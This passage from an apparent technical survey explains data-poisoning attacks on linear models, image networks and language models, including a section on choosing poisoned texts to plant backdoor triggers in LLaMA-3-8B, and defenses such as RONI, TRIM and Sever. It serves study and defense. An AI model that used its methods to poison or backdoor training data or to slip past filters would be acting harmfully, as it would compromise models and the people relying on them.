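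Some of the increase in the Enron experiment may not have come from poisoning, since a model with ten times the recommended regularization would probably lose accuracy on clean data too. Cinà and colleagues, by contrast, found linear classifiers less robust with weaker regularization (C = 100) than with stronger regularization (C = 1). Their training sets had only 300 or 400 images, fewer than the number of features, and they computed the gradient attack separately for each model. Koh and colleagues kept the poisoning points fixed, used a larger training set and added a filter. Any of these differences could explain why the effect reversed.

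Carnerero-Cano and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, argue that the fault lies in fixing the regularization in advance. In their formulation, the defender chooses its strength by performance on a small trusted data set, and the attacker takes into account how the poison will change that choice. In experiments on several data sets and classifiers, a constant chosen beforehand could harm performance, whereas L2 and L1 regularization reduced the effect of the attack when the defender learned the constant from trusted data. (L1 regularization penalizes the absolute values of the weights, L2 their squares.)

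This is compatible with what Koh and colleagues found, because their defender always used a preset λ. In the invented example, the defender could use a few trusted points to find that λ = 0.05 gives an error of 50%, and would then choose the smaller value. Neither study supports simply regularizing more. The better policy, choosing λ with trusted points, requires clean data that the attacker cannot alter. Trusted-data filters are effective because they have the same kind of data.

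### Why some data sets resist

The attacks that multiplied the error on Enron hardly raised it on MNIST-1-7. This could mean that MNIST-1-7 is hard to poison, or that nobody has found an effective attack. To investigate this, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, worked out the best possible attack for a simple case.

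In that case, each class follows a normal distribution along a single feature, with means Δ apart and the same standard deviation σ. Training determines only where the boundary lies and which side of it is positive. The attacker can place points anywhere from −u to u. Suya and colleagues prove that an optimal attack needs points at no more than two locations, −u and u, each with the wrong label for that end.

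Such an attack can either reverse the classifier's direction or shift its boundary. It reverses the direction if the poisoning points have enough loss, which is more likely when u is large and less likely when Δ/σ is large. Nearly every prediction then becomes wrong if the classes are well separated. Otherwise, the attacker can only shift the boundary, and the damage depends on how many clean points lie near it. If Δ = 4σ, shifting the boundary by half a standard deviation raises the error from 2.3% to 3.7%. If Δ = 2σ, the same shift raises it from 15.9% to 18.8%, about twice the increase.

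Suya and colleagues extend these ideas to many features by projecting all points onto the weight vector of the clean model. They measure the separation between the projected class means (Sep), the standard deviation within the classes (SD), and the range of values that permitted poisoning points can take (Size). A data set that resists poisoning should have high Sep/SD and Sep/Size.

They then ran the influence, KKT and min-max attacks, along with a model-targeted attack, on linear SVMs at ε = 3% without any filter. The four performed similarly in most cases, which is further evidence that the search method matters less than the data. The table shows the increase in error under the strongest attack. Adult consists of census records, and Filtered Enron leaves out the 3% of emails closest to the clean model's boundary.

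| Data set | Clean error | Increase (percentage points) | Sep/SD | Sep/Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 and 7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, 6 and 9 | 0.3% | 2.7 | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST, 4 and 9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

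Clean error predicts vulnerability poorly. Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error and the largest increase in error, while Adult has by far the highest clean error and a small increase. The two ratios predict vulnerability much better. They also explain why error increases so much more on Enron than on Dogfish, although both have roughly one training example per feature.

The Adult result calls for some caution because Suya and colleagues computed the ratios only on test points that the clean model classifies correctly. For Adult, this excludes more than a fifth of the test points, including those that are hardest to separate. When they used all the test points, the ratios tracked Adult's final error instead of the increase in error. The choice made little difference for the other data sets. Three of the seven data sets come from MNIST and two from Enron, so the table contains fewer than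 seven independent cases.

A theorem connects the ratios to the min-max bound. Steinhardt and colleagues look for the θ that makes U(θ) smallest, whereas Suya and colleagues simply insert the clean model. For the hinge loss, this gives

$$\text{error}\;\le\;\text{clean loss}+\varepsilon\,(1+\text{Size}).$$

A high Sep/SD goes with a low clean loss, and a small permitted range lowers the poisoning term. But the bound is far too loose to predict actual errors. Suppose the clean model assigns values of 2 and −2 to the average points of the two classes, so that Sep is 4. With the Sep/Size ratio of MNIST-1-7, Size is about 17 and the poisoning term is about 0.55. The bound would then allow an error of more than 55%, while the strongest attack reached 3.6%. With Enron's ratio, the poisoning term is about 12, so the bound places no limit on the error.

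An outlier filter works partly by reducing Size, which limits how far the poisoning points can go, but it cannot reduce the overlap between classes. On Enron, the strongest attack raised the error to 34.8% without a filter and to 28.8% when the defender used the L2 and slab filters together. The filters increased Sep/Size from 0.01 to 0.11 and left Sep/SD at about 1.18. The digits 4 and 9 have a similar Sep/Size, but the attack raised their error by only 6.6 points, compared with about 26 points for Enron with the filters.

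Better features might make a model less vulnerable to poisoning. Suya and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships, using features from image networks of different quality. As the networks improved, both ratios rose and the attacks did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between each ratio and the increase in error. They acknowledge that their evidence is mostly correlational, although changing one factor at a time on MNIST-1-7 also changed the vulnerability gradually. The truck and ship experiment also assumes that nobody has poisoned the network that supplies the features.

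## Neural networks and language models

The attacks described so far targeted linear models, or networks in which the defender retrained only the top layer. The training loss was convex in both cases, but it is not when a network learns all its layers. At first, the gradient attacks that had ruined small linear classifiers did almost nothing to such networks.

### What breaks without convexity

A two-layer network can be as small as two numbers. Take the twenty clean points at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) again, but replace the parameter θ with a product, so that the model predicts y = abx. Half the average squared error is then

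$$\tfrac12(1-ab)^2.$$

This loss is zero wherever ab = 1, so the best parameters form a curve rather than a single point. Training that starts at a = b = 0.5 ends at a = b = 1, while training that starts at a = 2 and b = 0.1 ends elsewhere on the curve. Software usually draws the starting values at random, so the trained parameters depend on that draw as well as on the data.

The influence formula has a further problem here. At a = b = 1, the Hessian is

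$$\begin{bmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{bmatrix},$$

which has no inverse, because raising a and lowering b by the same small amount barely changes the loss. A common repair, known as damping, adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry. The matrix then has an inverse, but the resulting estimate can depend on the number chosen.

A zero gradient no longer guarantees a minimum either. At a = b = 0, the model predicts 0 for every input and the gradient is zero, but the loss curves upward in one direction and downward in another. Mei and Zhu's condition for the end of training would therefore hold at this point, although training almost never ends there.

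All the points on the curve ab = 1 give the same predictions. In a large network, two training runs on the same data can give different predictions for some inputs because they started from different values or saw the examples in a different order. A few poisoning points may change a prediction less than a new random seed does, so an attacker who checks only one run can mistake a change caused by the seed for an effect of the poisoning.

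*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, 2017) points to a more practical obstacle. The influence formula assumes training has reached a point where the gradient is zero, but developers usually stop training a network well before that.

### Differentiating through the training steps

Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid both the inverse Hessian and the need for a minimum by treating training as a finite sequence of steps. Gradient descent with step size η computes

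$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta_t;x),$$

and the attacker can differentiate each step with respect to the poisoning point x. Write s_t for the derivative of the test loss with respect to θ_t. After T steps, s_T is simply the test gradient. The attacker then works backwards:

$$s_t=(I-\eta H_t)\,s_{t+1},\qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{test}}}{\partial x}=-\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}M_t^\top s_{t+1},$$

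where H_t is the Hessian and M_t the mixed derivative at step t. Both appear only in products with a vector, which are cheap to compute.

In the simplified case of constant curvature h in one direction, the influence formula multiplies the mixed derivative by 1/h. Differentiating through T steps of size η multiplies it by (1 − (1 − ηh)^T)/h instead. The table compares the two factors for T = 200 and η = 1.

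| Curvature h | Factor in the influence formula | Factor after 200 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 181 |
| 0 | does not exist | 200 |
| −0.01 | −100 | 632 |
| −0.1 | −10 | 1.9 billion |

The two factors agree where the curvature is high. Where it is low, training has had too little time to respond fully, and the step-by-step factor reflects this. Where it is negative, the influence formula gives the wrong sign and would send the attacker in the wrong direction. The step-by-step factor has the right sign but can become enormous. When it does, the derivative is correct only for extremely small changes to the data, so it is useless for choosing a step of practical size. In a real network, the curvature changes during training, which usually stops the factor's growth eventually.

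### Running training backwards

The backward pass needs the parameters from every training step, in reverse order. Storing them all takes too much memory for a large network. Muñoz-González and colleagues adapted back-gradient optimization from earlier methods for tuning training settings. It keeps only the final parameters and recovers the earlier ones by undoing the training steps, adding back the gradient that each step subtracted.

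Muñoz-González and colleagues write that reversing gradient descent is feasible with a fixed step size. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) classifies plain gradient descent as not reversible. A short calculation supports the 2025 paper. Suppose a step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 0.9, taking it from 1 to 0.9. The old position is unknown, so the reverse step uses the gradient at the new position and moves back by 0.09 instead of 0.1, which gives a distance of 0.99. Over 100 steps these errors compound, and the attacker recovers only 37% of the original distance.

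Smaller steps make the error much smaller. If each step reduces the distance by 1% instead of 10%, 100 reversed steps recover 99% of it. Solving exactly for the old position removes this error but magnifies rounding errors. With 10% steps, each reversed step divides by 0.9, so after 200 steps a rounding error has grown by a factor of about 1.4 billion.

The method also saves time because the attacker can stop the simulated training early. Muñoz-González and colleagues used 60 to 200 steps, depending on the model and data, in their experiments on linear models and a small network.

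### Strong on linear models, weak on a convolutional network

In the spam experiment, Muñoz-González and colleagues trained on 100 emails from Spambase and added up to 20 poisoning points. When the attacker controlled about 15% of the training data, the error of two linear classifiers rose to as much as 30%. The error of a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons reached 25%. On a set of 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs, the small network was about as vulnerable as the linear models.

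They also attacked a logistic regression that recognized all ten MNIST digits, trained on 1,000 images. Sixty poisoning images, a poisoning fraction of 6%, nearly doubled its error. In a targeted version meant to make the model read 8s as 3s, fewer than 40 poisoning images raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50%.

The attack was much less successful against a convolutional network, a type designed for images, with more than 450,000 parameters. The network trained on 1,000 images to distinguish the digits 1, 5 and 6, and the attacker added ten more, or 1%. Across five random splits of the data, the error rose slightly but not significantly. The same number of added images raised the error of a logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%. Images optimized against the logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network.

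Muñoz-González and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of poisoned data can significantly compromise neural networks. Their evidence comes from a ten-neuron network trained on small data sets, while their results on a convolutional network suggest the opposite. They acknowledge that deep networks seemed more resilient and call for a fuller evaluation. They applied no outlier filter and left such defenses to future work.

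### The first attacks on full image data sets

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, by Lu, Kamath and Yu, repeated the back-gradient attack on 42,000 MNIST training images with a poisoning fraction of 3%. The attack lowered the accuracy of a convolutional network by 0.09 percentage points and took 2,153 hours, or about three months. The paper also found that gradient attacks become less effective as the training set grows, even when the poisoning fraction stays the same.

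Decoy parameters were hard to use instead, because Koh and colleagues had found theirs by training on mislabeled examples, and wrong labels barely affected the networks in the 2022 experiments. Adding as many mislabeled images as clean ones lowered the accuracy of two networks by at most 0.1 points.

*Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* instead proposes Total Gradient Descent Ascent (TGDA). The attacker trains a second network, the generator, to turn clean images and their labels into poisoning images, so all the poisoning points come from one set of parameters. The attacker also simulates the defender's network, training it for 20 steps per generator update. To compute the attack gradient, the attacker applies the influence formula to the simulated network while it is still in training and solves the linear system with conjugate gradients. Conjugate gradients assume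 that the loss has positive curvature in every direction, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

With a poisoning fraction of 3%, TGDA lowered accuracy on MNIST by 2.8 points for logistic regression, 1.5 for a three-layer network and 1.1 for the convolutional network. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard deep image network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. The ResNet-18 attack took 162 hours on eight graphics processors. The poisoning images kept their correct labels in every experiment.

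The filter tests covered only MNIST. Removing the 3% of training points with the highest loss reduced the damage to the convolutional network only from 1.11 to 1.10 points. A filter called Sever, which removes points whose gradients stand out from the rest, reduced it to 0.98. These results suggest that the poisoning points were hard to find, but the attack did so little damage even without a filter that the tests are weak evidence of how the filters would handle a more harmful one.

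The paper also tested attacks in which the attacker computes the poisoning points on one model, the surrogate, and the defender trains another. Points made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 0.27 percentage points. Points made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 percentage points, more than points made for logistic regression itself did. Muñoz-González and colleagues had found the reverse, that points from linear models transferred better, and Demontis and colleagues had also found simpler surrogates more effective. The studies differed in training set size, models and attacks, so their results don't establish a general rule about surrogates.

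### How much poison a target model requires

In *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) asked whether the earlier attacks were poorly optimized or whether networks are inherently hard to poison. They altered a network's trained parameters directly to produce damaging target parameters, then worked out how many poisoning points would make training end at those targets.

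As in the KKT attack of Koh and colleagues, the poisoning points must cancel the gradient of the clean data at the target parameters w. For logistic regression without regularization, a poisoning point with label y has the gradient −yx/(1 + e^m), where m = y w·x. Its inner product with w is −m/(1 + e^m), which has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.278, however far away the point is. A point can push w to grow only if the model already classifies it correctly, and this push weakens as the model fits the point better.

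Now suppose the clean data push w to shrink, so that the inner product of w with the clean gradient is a positive number c. The poisoning points have to cancel c, and each can contribute at most 0.278. The attacker therefore needs

$$\varepsilon\;\ge\;\frac{c}{0.278}\approx 3.6\,c.$$

If c = 0.05, the attacker needs a poisoning fraction of at least 18%. With 3%, the attacker can reach only targets with c below about 0.008. Least squares has no such threshold when features and labels are unbounded, because a single point can then contribute as large a gradient as necessary in either direction.

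For a neural network, the last layer has to meet a similar condition, so the threshold still rules out some targets. Meeting it does not guarantee success, because the gradients in the earlier layers have to balance too, and even then training may end at a different point with zero gradient. Lu and colleagues calculated thresholds of 98% to 248% for the networks they attacked, so an attacker would need about as many poisoning points as clean ones, or more. They used the two-class formula, which they found more predictive than the bound they proved for several classes. That bound is lower, by a factor of about 4 for ten classes.

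### Valid pixels make a large difference

An attack can do damage without reaching its target parameters. Gradient Canceling, a method by Lu and colleagues, moves the poisoning points to make the total gradient at those parameters as small as possible. With a poisoning fraction of 3%, it lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for TGDA.

These poisoning points did not have to be valid images. The table shows how much the attack reduced accuracy on MNIST, also at 3%, with and without clipping pixel values to the range of the clean data.

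| Model | Unclipped | Clipped | Clipped, with the Sever filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 11.3 | 9.7 |
| Three-layer network | 6.1 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Clipping removed about 40% to 50% of the damage, more than the filter removed afterward. Clipping is the most basic rule for valid inputs, and saving an image in an ordinary file applies it automatically.

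The effect appears to be even larger on CIFAR-10. When Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Canceling on that dataset with valid images and a poisoning fraction of 2.5%, it reduced accuracy by less than one point. They attribute the difference from the published result to the requirement for valid images. Their training procedure also differed from that of Lu and colleagues, so the requirement may not explain the whole difference.

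### Metagradients

Engstrom and colleagues returned to differentiating through training, but solved the memory problem differently. They use the term metagradient for the derivative of a trained model's output with respect to any part of the training setup, including the data. Their algorithm, Replay, makes training deterministic by fixing the order of the examples and every other random choice. It saves the parameters at a few points and reruns the training between them to recover the rest.

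With a branching number k, the algorithm stores roughly k log_k(T) sets of parameters and runs training 1 + log_k(T) times. For T = 1,024 steps and k = 4, it stores about 20 sets instead of 1,024 and runs training six times. The backward pass adds more computation because it has to differentiate calculations that already contain gradients. But the algorithm follows the actual training steps without reversing them, and its result is exact apart from ordinary rounding.

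Exact derivatives were not enough, because Engstrom and colleagues often obtained infinite values for standard training procedures, an extreme form of the growth in the last row of the curvature table. They therefore looked for training procedures whose results change smoothly with the data. To test for this, they changed the training data slightly in a random direction, then by twice as much, and checked whether the parameters kept moving the same way. Wider networks did better, as did networks with a smaller final output and with normalization placed before the nonlinear functions. These design changes had little effect on accuracy.

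The poisoning experiment used 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images and let the attacker replace 1,000 of them (2.5%). The attacker started with the real images, moved every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that raised the validation loss, and clipped the values to the valid range. The attacker could also change the labels, including by dividing a label among several classes. At each step, a new model trained from a new random start on freshly shuffled data, so the poison could not depend on a single training run.

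Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. But the attacker cannot choose the defender's training procedure, so Engstrom and colleagues also added the finished poisoning points to the training data of a standard network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%. This 10.2-point drop better represents an attack on an ordinary defender, and it is still more than ten times the drop they measured for Gradient Canceling.

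| Attack | Data and model | Poisoning fraction | Accuracy lost (points) | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-gradient | MNIST, convolutional network | 3% | 0.1 | none |
| TGDA | MNIST, convolutional network | 3% | 1.1 (1.0 with Sever) | loss, influence and Sever |
| TGDA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3% | 5.5 | none |
| Gradient Canceling, unclipped | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 3% | 13.7 | none |
| Gradient Canceling, valid images | CIFAR-10 | 2.5% | less than 1 | none |
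| Metagradient, valid images | CIFAR-10, smooth training | 2.5% | 14 | none |
| Metagradient, valid images | CIFAR-10, standard training | 2.5% | 10.2 | none |

The metagradient result shows that earlier attacks were weak partly because they were poorly optimized, but it does not show that a metagradient attack would get past a filter. The attack only had to keep images and labels valid, and attacks on linear models with no other constraint often produce conspicuous outliers. An attacker could also project the poisoned data onto the set of points a filter accepts, as Koh and colleagues did, but how much this would weaken the attack is unknown.

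### Can an attacker trust influence estimates?

Computing a metagradient means training the model several times, so an attacker may prefer the influence formula, which takes less computation. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) compared the formula's estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones, and accuracy varied with the network's design, the regularization and the test point. An attacker who ranks training examples by these estimates may therefore choose the wrong ones. The variation between test points is a particular problem for targeted attacks, where errors are not averaged over a whole test set.

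Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agree that the estimates match retraining poorly in nonlinear networks. But they found that the formula often gives a good approximation of what happens when one example's weight is changed and the trained network is trained further, with a penalty for moving the parameters or changing the predictions on other examples. The formula should therefore be more useful against a defender who briefly updates an existing model than against one who trains from scratch.

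The dispute is thus more about which kind of retraining the calculation describes than about whether it is correct. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) address that mismatch in *MAGIC* by using metagradients to estimate how a particular training run would respond to adding or removing data, and they describe the estimates as nearly optimal. To get this accuracy, an attacker has to simulate the defender's training closely, and an estimate for one random seed may not carry over to another.

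Errors matter most to an attacker who scores every example once and keeps the best ones, because this attacker never retrains the model. A gradient attack retrains after each step, which corrects its errors.

### Choosing poison for language models

In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) studied how an attacker's choice of training texts affects a backdoor attack on a language model. Researchers usually test such attacks with randomly chosen poisoning examples. In three experiments on LLaMA-3-8B, the success rate (how often the trigger worked) ranged from 3% to 80% depending only on which examples the attacker chose. The model, the clean data and the number of poisoning examples stayed the same.

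The number of poisoning documents, such as the 250 reported by Souly and colleagues, only partly determines the danger. A defender who tests random sets of documents may seriously underestimate the worst case.

Muhamed and colleagues distinguish two reasons why influence scores choose poor sets. One is that the scores themselves are inaccurate, and here they cite Basu and colleagues. The other would remain even if every score were exact, because the effects of poisoning examples do not simply add up. For a set of examples, they write the attack's success as

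$$R=c+\sum_i a_i z_i+\sum_{i<j}b_{ij}z_iz_j+\cdots,$$

where z_i is 1 if the set contains example i and 0 otherwise. The number a_i is the effect of one example alone, and b_ij is the extra effect of having two together. An individual score can capture only a_i.

Suppose training examples A, B and C raise an attack's success rate by 20, 18 and 10 points on their own. A and B are nearly identical, so together they raise it by only 22 points. A and C complement each other and together raise it by 35. An attacker who can use two examples and picks those with the highest individual scores will choose A and B, although A and C would do far more damage. More accurate individual scores would not help. Muhamed and colleagues found that pursuing such a score too aggressively can even reduce the attack's success.

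Testing every set is impossible, because there are about 10²¹ ways to choose nine examples from 900 and each test requires fine-tuning the model. The paper's method instead learns from a few hundred such tests to predict the success of whole sets. It raised the success rate by an average of 30 percentage points over the best influence methods. It does not need the model's gradients. Muhamed and colleagues also applied it to models that write code or act as agents, and to Kimi-K2.5, which they could fine-tune only through an online interface.

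The comparison suggests that influence estimates are currently a poor guide for this kind of attack. However, the learned method requires the attacker to imitate the defender's fine-tuning hundreds of times. A predictor trained on small-scale tests did also work for full-scale fine-tuning. The main results report how often the attack succeeds, not how often a filter detects the chosen texts.

A poisoned text described as "stealthy" is not necessarily hard to detect. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use the word to mean that poisoned data are hard to detect, while others mean that there are few poisoning examples, that the labels are correct, or that the model still works well on clean inputs. A model can work well on clean inputs even if a simple filter would have removed every poisoning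 text.

### Why text is harder to project

A gradient step can change a pixel slightly, and clipping usually leaves most of that change in place. Text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words). A language model represents each token as a vector, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move that vector. Only the vectors of actual tokens correspond to text, so the moved vector must be projected onto the nearest one. If the nearest other token is 1 unit away, a step of 0.4 units leaves the original token nearest, and projection undoes the step. A step long enough to reach another token may be too long for the gradient to predict its effect.

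The random rounding that Koh and colleagues used for word counts does not solve this problem. A language model's response to its token vectors is not linear, so the average effect of several rounded texts can differ greatly from the effect of the unrounded version. The attacker also cannot try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens.

The feasible set is also harder to describe, because fluent text on a given subject has no simple formula like the one for a ball around a class centroid. If a filter rejects texts to which a language model assigns low probability, the attacker cannot correct each token separately, because changing one token also changes the probability of the tokens after it.

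An attacker who selects complete texts from a pool avoids the projection, because every candidate is already real text. The attacker can differentiate with respect to each text's weight instead of its words. Engstrom and colleagues used this approach to improve a model, choosing among 270,679 examples to fine-tune Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters. Their selection raised accuracy by 1.5 points on a reasoning test and 1.3 points on a general knowledge test, compared with training on all the examples. Their poisoning experiment used only images, so it remains unclear how much an attacker could lower a language model's general accuracy this way.

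Selection also makes some filters easier to plan for. If a fixed filter judges each text on its own, the attacker can remove the texts it rejects from the pool before choosing. A filter that compares the training texts is harder to plan for, because whether it accepts a text depends on the others selected.

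## Defenses that go beyond removing outliers

An outlier filter scores each training point by its position or its loss. A concentrated attack gets past the filter because copies of a point look normal next to one another. A defender can instead measure how a point affects the trained model, or limit how much any point can affect it.

### Testing each point on trusted data

Reject on Negative Impact (RONI) comes from the 2008 paper in which Nelson and colleagues attacked a spam filter with dictionary emails. As Koh and colleagues describe it, the defender trains one model on trusted examples and another on the same examples plus one candidate point, then rejects the candidate if the two models differ significantly. The defender repeats this test for every point outside the trusted set.

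The test suits points that do a lot of harm on their own. A dictionary email changes the scores of thousands of words at once, so it should visibly change a model trained on a small trusted set. The test is less suited to attacks that use many weak points.

Suppose the trusted set is the twenty clean points of the least-squares example, where θ = 1, and the defender rejects any candidate that changes θ by more than 0.05. The point (1, −1) fails, because it lowers θ to 0.905. A point at (0.5, −1) lowers θ only to 0.963, so it passes. Every further copy passes too, because the defender tests each one against the trusted set alone. Ten accepted copies lower θ to 0.67, and forty lower it to 0.

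A stricter threshold would catch these points but also reject more clean ones, especially if the trusted set is small and every addition changes the model noticeably. RONI also requires one training run per candidate, or about 25,000 runs for the IMDB film reviews.

Koh and colleagues mention two other kinds of information that a defender might use. One is when each example arrived. Cretu and colleagues (2008) reasoned that in data collected over a long period, an attack would appear only in short intervals. An attacker could evade this defense by adding points slowly. The other kind is a record of past attacks, such as transactions that a retailer knows to be fraudulent. A defender can train a detector on these, but future poisoning points may not resemble past ones.

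### Trimmed regression

TRIM, which Jagielski and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a defense for regression, where the label is a number, and needs no trusted data. Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger (2020) explain the algorithm in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses*. The defender guesses what fraction of the data is poisoned and fits a model to a random subset with as many points as are presumed clean. The defender then selects the same number of points, this time those with the smallest errors, refits the model to them, and repeats until the selection stops changing.

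With five copies of (2, −1) added to the twenty clean points, a typical random subset of 20 contains 16 clean points and 4 copies, which gives θ = 0.25. The clean points then have residuals of 0.75 and the copies 1.5. TRIM keeps the twenty clean points, and the next fit returns θ to 1.

The single point at (40.5, −1) is harder to remove. Unless the first random subset omits it, the fitted line passes closer to it than to the clean points, so TRIM drops a clean point and keeps the poisoning point in every round. A defender could restart from other subsets and keep the result with the lowest total error, but few random subsets of a large data set would exclude every poisoning point.

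TRIM also depends on a guess of the poisoning fraction. A low guess leaves poisoning points in the data, and a high one discards useful clean points. According to Müller and colleagues, the original evaluation covered three data sets and assumed that the defender knew the true fraction. Their version, iTrim, runs TRIM with increasing guesses and stops once a larger guess no longer sharply reduces the training loss.

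Müller and colleagues tested both versions on 26 data sets with seven regression methods. One data set contains patients' doses of the blood thinner warfarin, collected by 59 contributors who each supplied 1.7% of the data on average. Adding 2% poisoning points raised the median error across the seven methods from 8.49 to 11.07 and reduced the number of patients with an acceptable predicted dose by about 21%. With iTrim, the median error was 8.51.

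The attack in these tests, Flip, takes real examples and moves each label to the opposite end of its permitted range. It was not designed to evade TRIM, and it tends to produce the large residuals that TRIM removes. Huber regression, an older method that limits the effect of points with large errors, resisted the same attack without filtering. Its error on the warfarin data rose only from 8.40 to 8.46.

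An attacker who knew about TRIM could choose points that fit well under decoy parameters, as Koh and colleagues did to pass the loss filter. Such points might also hide the sharp fall in training loss that iTrim relies on. The warfarin result is therefore good evidence that the defense works against crude label changes, but weak evidence that it would stop an attacker who plans for it.

Koh and colleagues consider a more radical way to limit the effect of badly fitted points. If the defender could directly minimize the number of misclassified points, each poisoning point would count as at most one error, however extreme it was. Poisoning points that made up a share ε of the whole training set could then raise the error on the clean training points by at most ε/(1 − ε), or 3.1 percentage points for a share of 3%. On Enron, attacks with about this share of poisoning points raised the test error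 of an SVM by about 20 points. However, minimizing the number of errors is computationally hard in general. A smooth loss with an upper limit would be easier to minimize but not convex, so an attacker might steer training toward a bad local minimum.

### Filtering on gradients

Sever removes points according to how they pull on the model's parameters. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), who introduced the method in *Sever*, start by training a model as usual on all the data. The defender then computes the gradient gᵢ of each point's loss at the trained parameters, subtracts the average gradient ḡ, and finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most. The score of point i is

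$$\tau_i=\big((g_i-\bar g)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender removes the points with the highest scores, retrains and repeats.

In the least-squares example, with half the squared error as the loss, a point's gradient is its signed error times x, so it combines how badly the model fits the point with how strongly the point can influence the fit.

| Poisoning points | Residual, clean | Residual, poisoning | Gradient, clean | Gradient, poisoning |
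|---|---|---|---|---|
| one at (40.5, −1) | 1.01 | 0.5 | −1.01 | 20.2 |
| five at (2, −1) | 0.75 | 1.5 | −0.75 | 3 |
| ten at (2, −1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

A filter on residuals fails in the first and last rows, but the gradients separate the poisoned points from the clean ones in all three. This happens because all the gradients must add up to zero once training has finished. If a few poisoned points keep the parameters away from where the clean data would put them, their average gradient must be larger than the clean average by a factor of 1/ε, which is about 33 when ε = 3%.

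Sever also removes the advantage of concentrating the poison. Enough copies of a poisoned point can pass the SVD filter by creating a new main direction in the data. But Sever discards points that extend far along the main direction of the gradients, and copies whose gradients all point the same way make that direction easier to find.

A filter on the length of each gradient can miss poisoned points whose gradients share a direction. Suppose a model has 5,116 parameters, as on the Enron dataset, and the clean gradients vary independently with standard deviation σ in each direction. A typical clean gradient then has length √5,116 σ ≈ 72σ, so the filter has to accept gradients that long. If 3% of the points were poisoned and had gradients of this length in one shared direction, they could cancel an average clean gradient of length about 2.1σ.

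### What coordinated points can still do

Sever does not stop every coordinated attack. Let G be the length of the average clean gradient at the trained parameters. It would be zero if training had ended where the clean data alone would put it, so G measures how far the attack has succeeded. The poisoning points must have an average gradient of length G/ε to balance it. For n clean points, they therefore add at least

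$$\varepsilon n\left(\frac{G}{\varepsilon}\right)^2=\frac{nG^2}{\varepsilon}$$

to the sum of squared gradients in that direction. The clean points may contribute up to about nσ², where σ limits how much their gradients vary in any direction. The attack becomes conspicuous when its contribution clearly exceeds this amount, which happens when G is larger than roughly σ√ε.

Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 9/10, the remaining gradient on the true distribution is at most a constant times σ√ε, plus any error from incomplete training. This limit does not grow with the number of parameters. With ε = 3%, σ√ε is about 0.17σ, compared with the 2.1σ that the filter on length would allow.

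An attacker can still exploit the small gradient that the defense allows to remain, most effectively in a direction where the loss has little curvature, because a small gradient there can mean a large change in the parameters. Reducing the poisoning fraction ε to a quarter only halves the allowed gradient. For SVMs and logistic regression, the theorem limits the increase in loss to the order of ε^(1/4), apart from constants and logarithmic factors. At ε = 1%, ε^(1/4) is 0.32, so the bound is weak at realistic poisoning fractions unless the constants are small.

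The guarantee also requires that the clean gradients do not vary much in any direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues acknowledge that real data often vary far more in a few directions than in the rest. An attacker could align the poisoning points with one of these directions, where they would stand out less.

### Sever on Enron

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever against the attack of Koh and colleagues on the Enron spam data. They tried 96 settings of the attack and compared Sever with several other defenses, including filters on distance, loss and gradient length. With ε = 1%, Sever's worst-case error was 7.34%, while the other defenses had worst-case errors of 13.4% to 20.5%. The error without poisoning was about 3%.

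With ε = 3%, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. Its error stayed at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks that Diakonikolas and colleagues examined, but the other six did much more damage. In those six, the model at first classified some poisoning points correctly and outside the margin, so their gradients were zero, which hid them from Sever. These points began to affect the model after the defender had removed other poisoning points and retrained. By then, Sever had finished its two rounds of filtering. A third round reduced the error to at most 7.4% in all six cases.

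Diakonikolas and colleagues added the third round after seeing which attacks had succeeded. An attacker who knew the number of rounds might add another layer of hidden points. The defender also used the true poisoning fraction to decide how many points to remove, which favors the defense, as in the original TRIM experiments.

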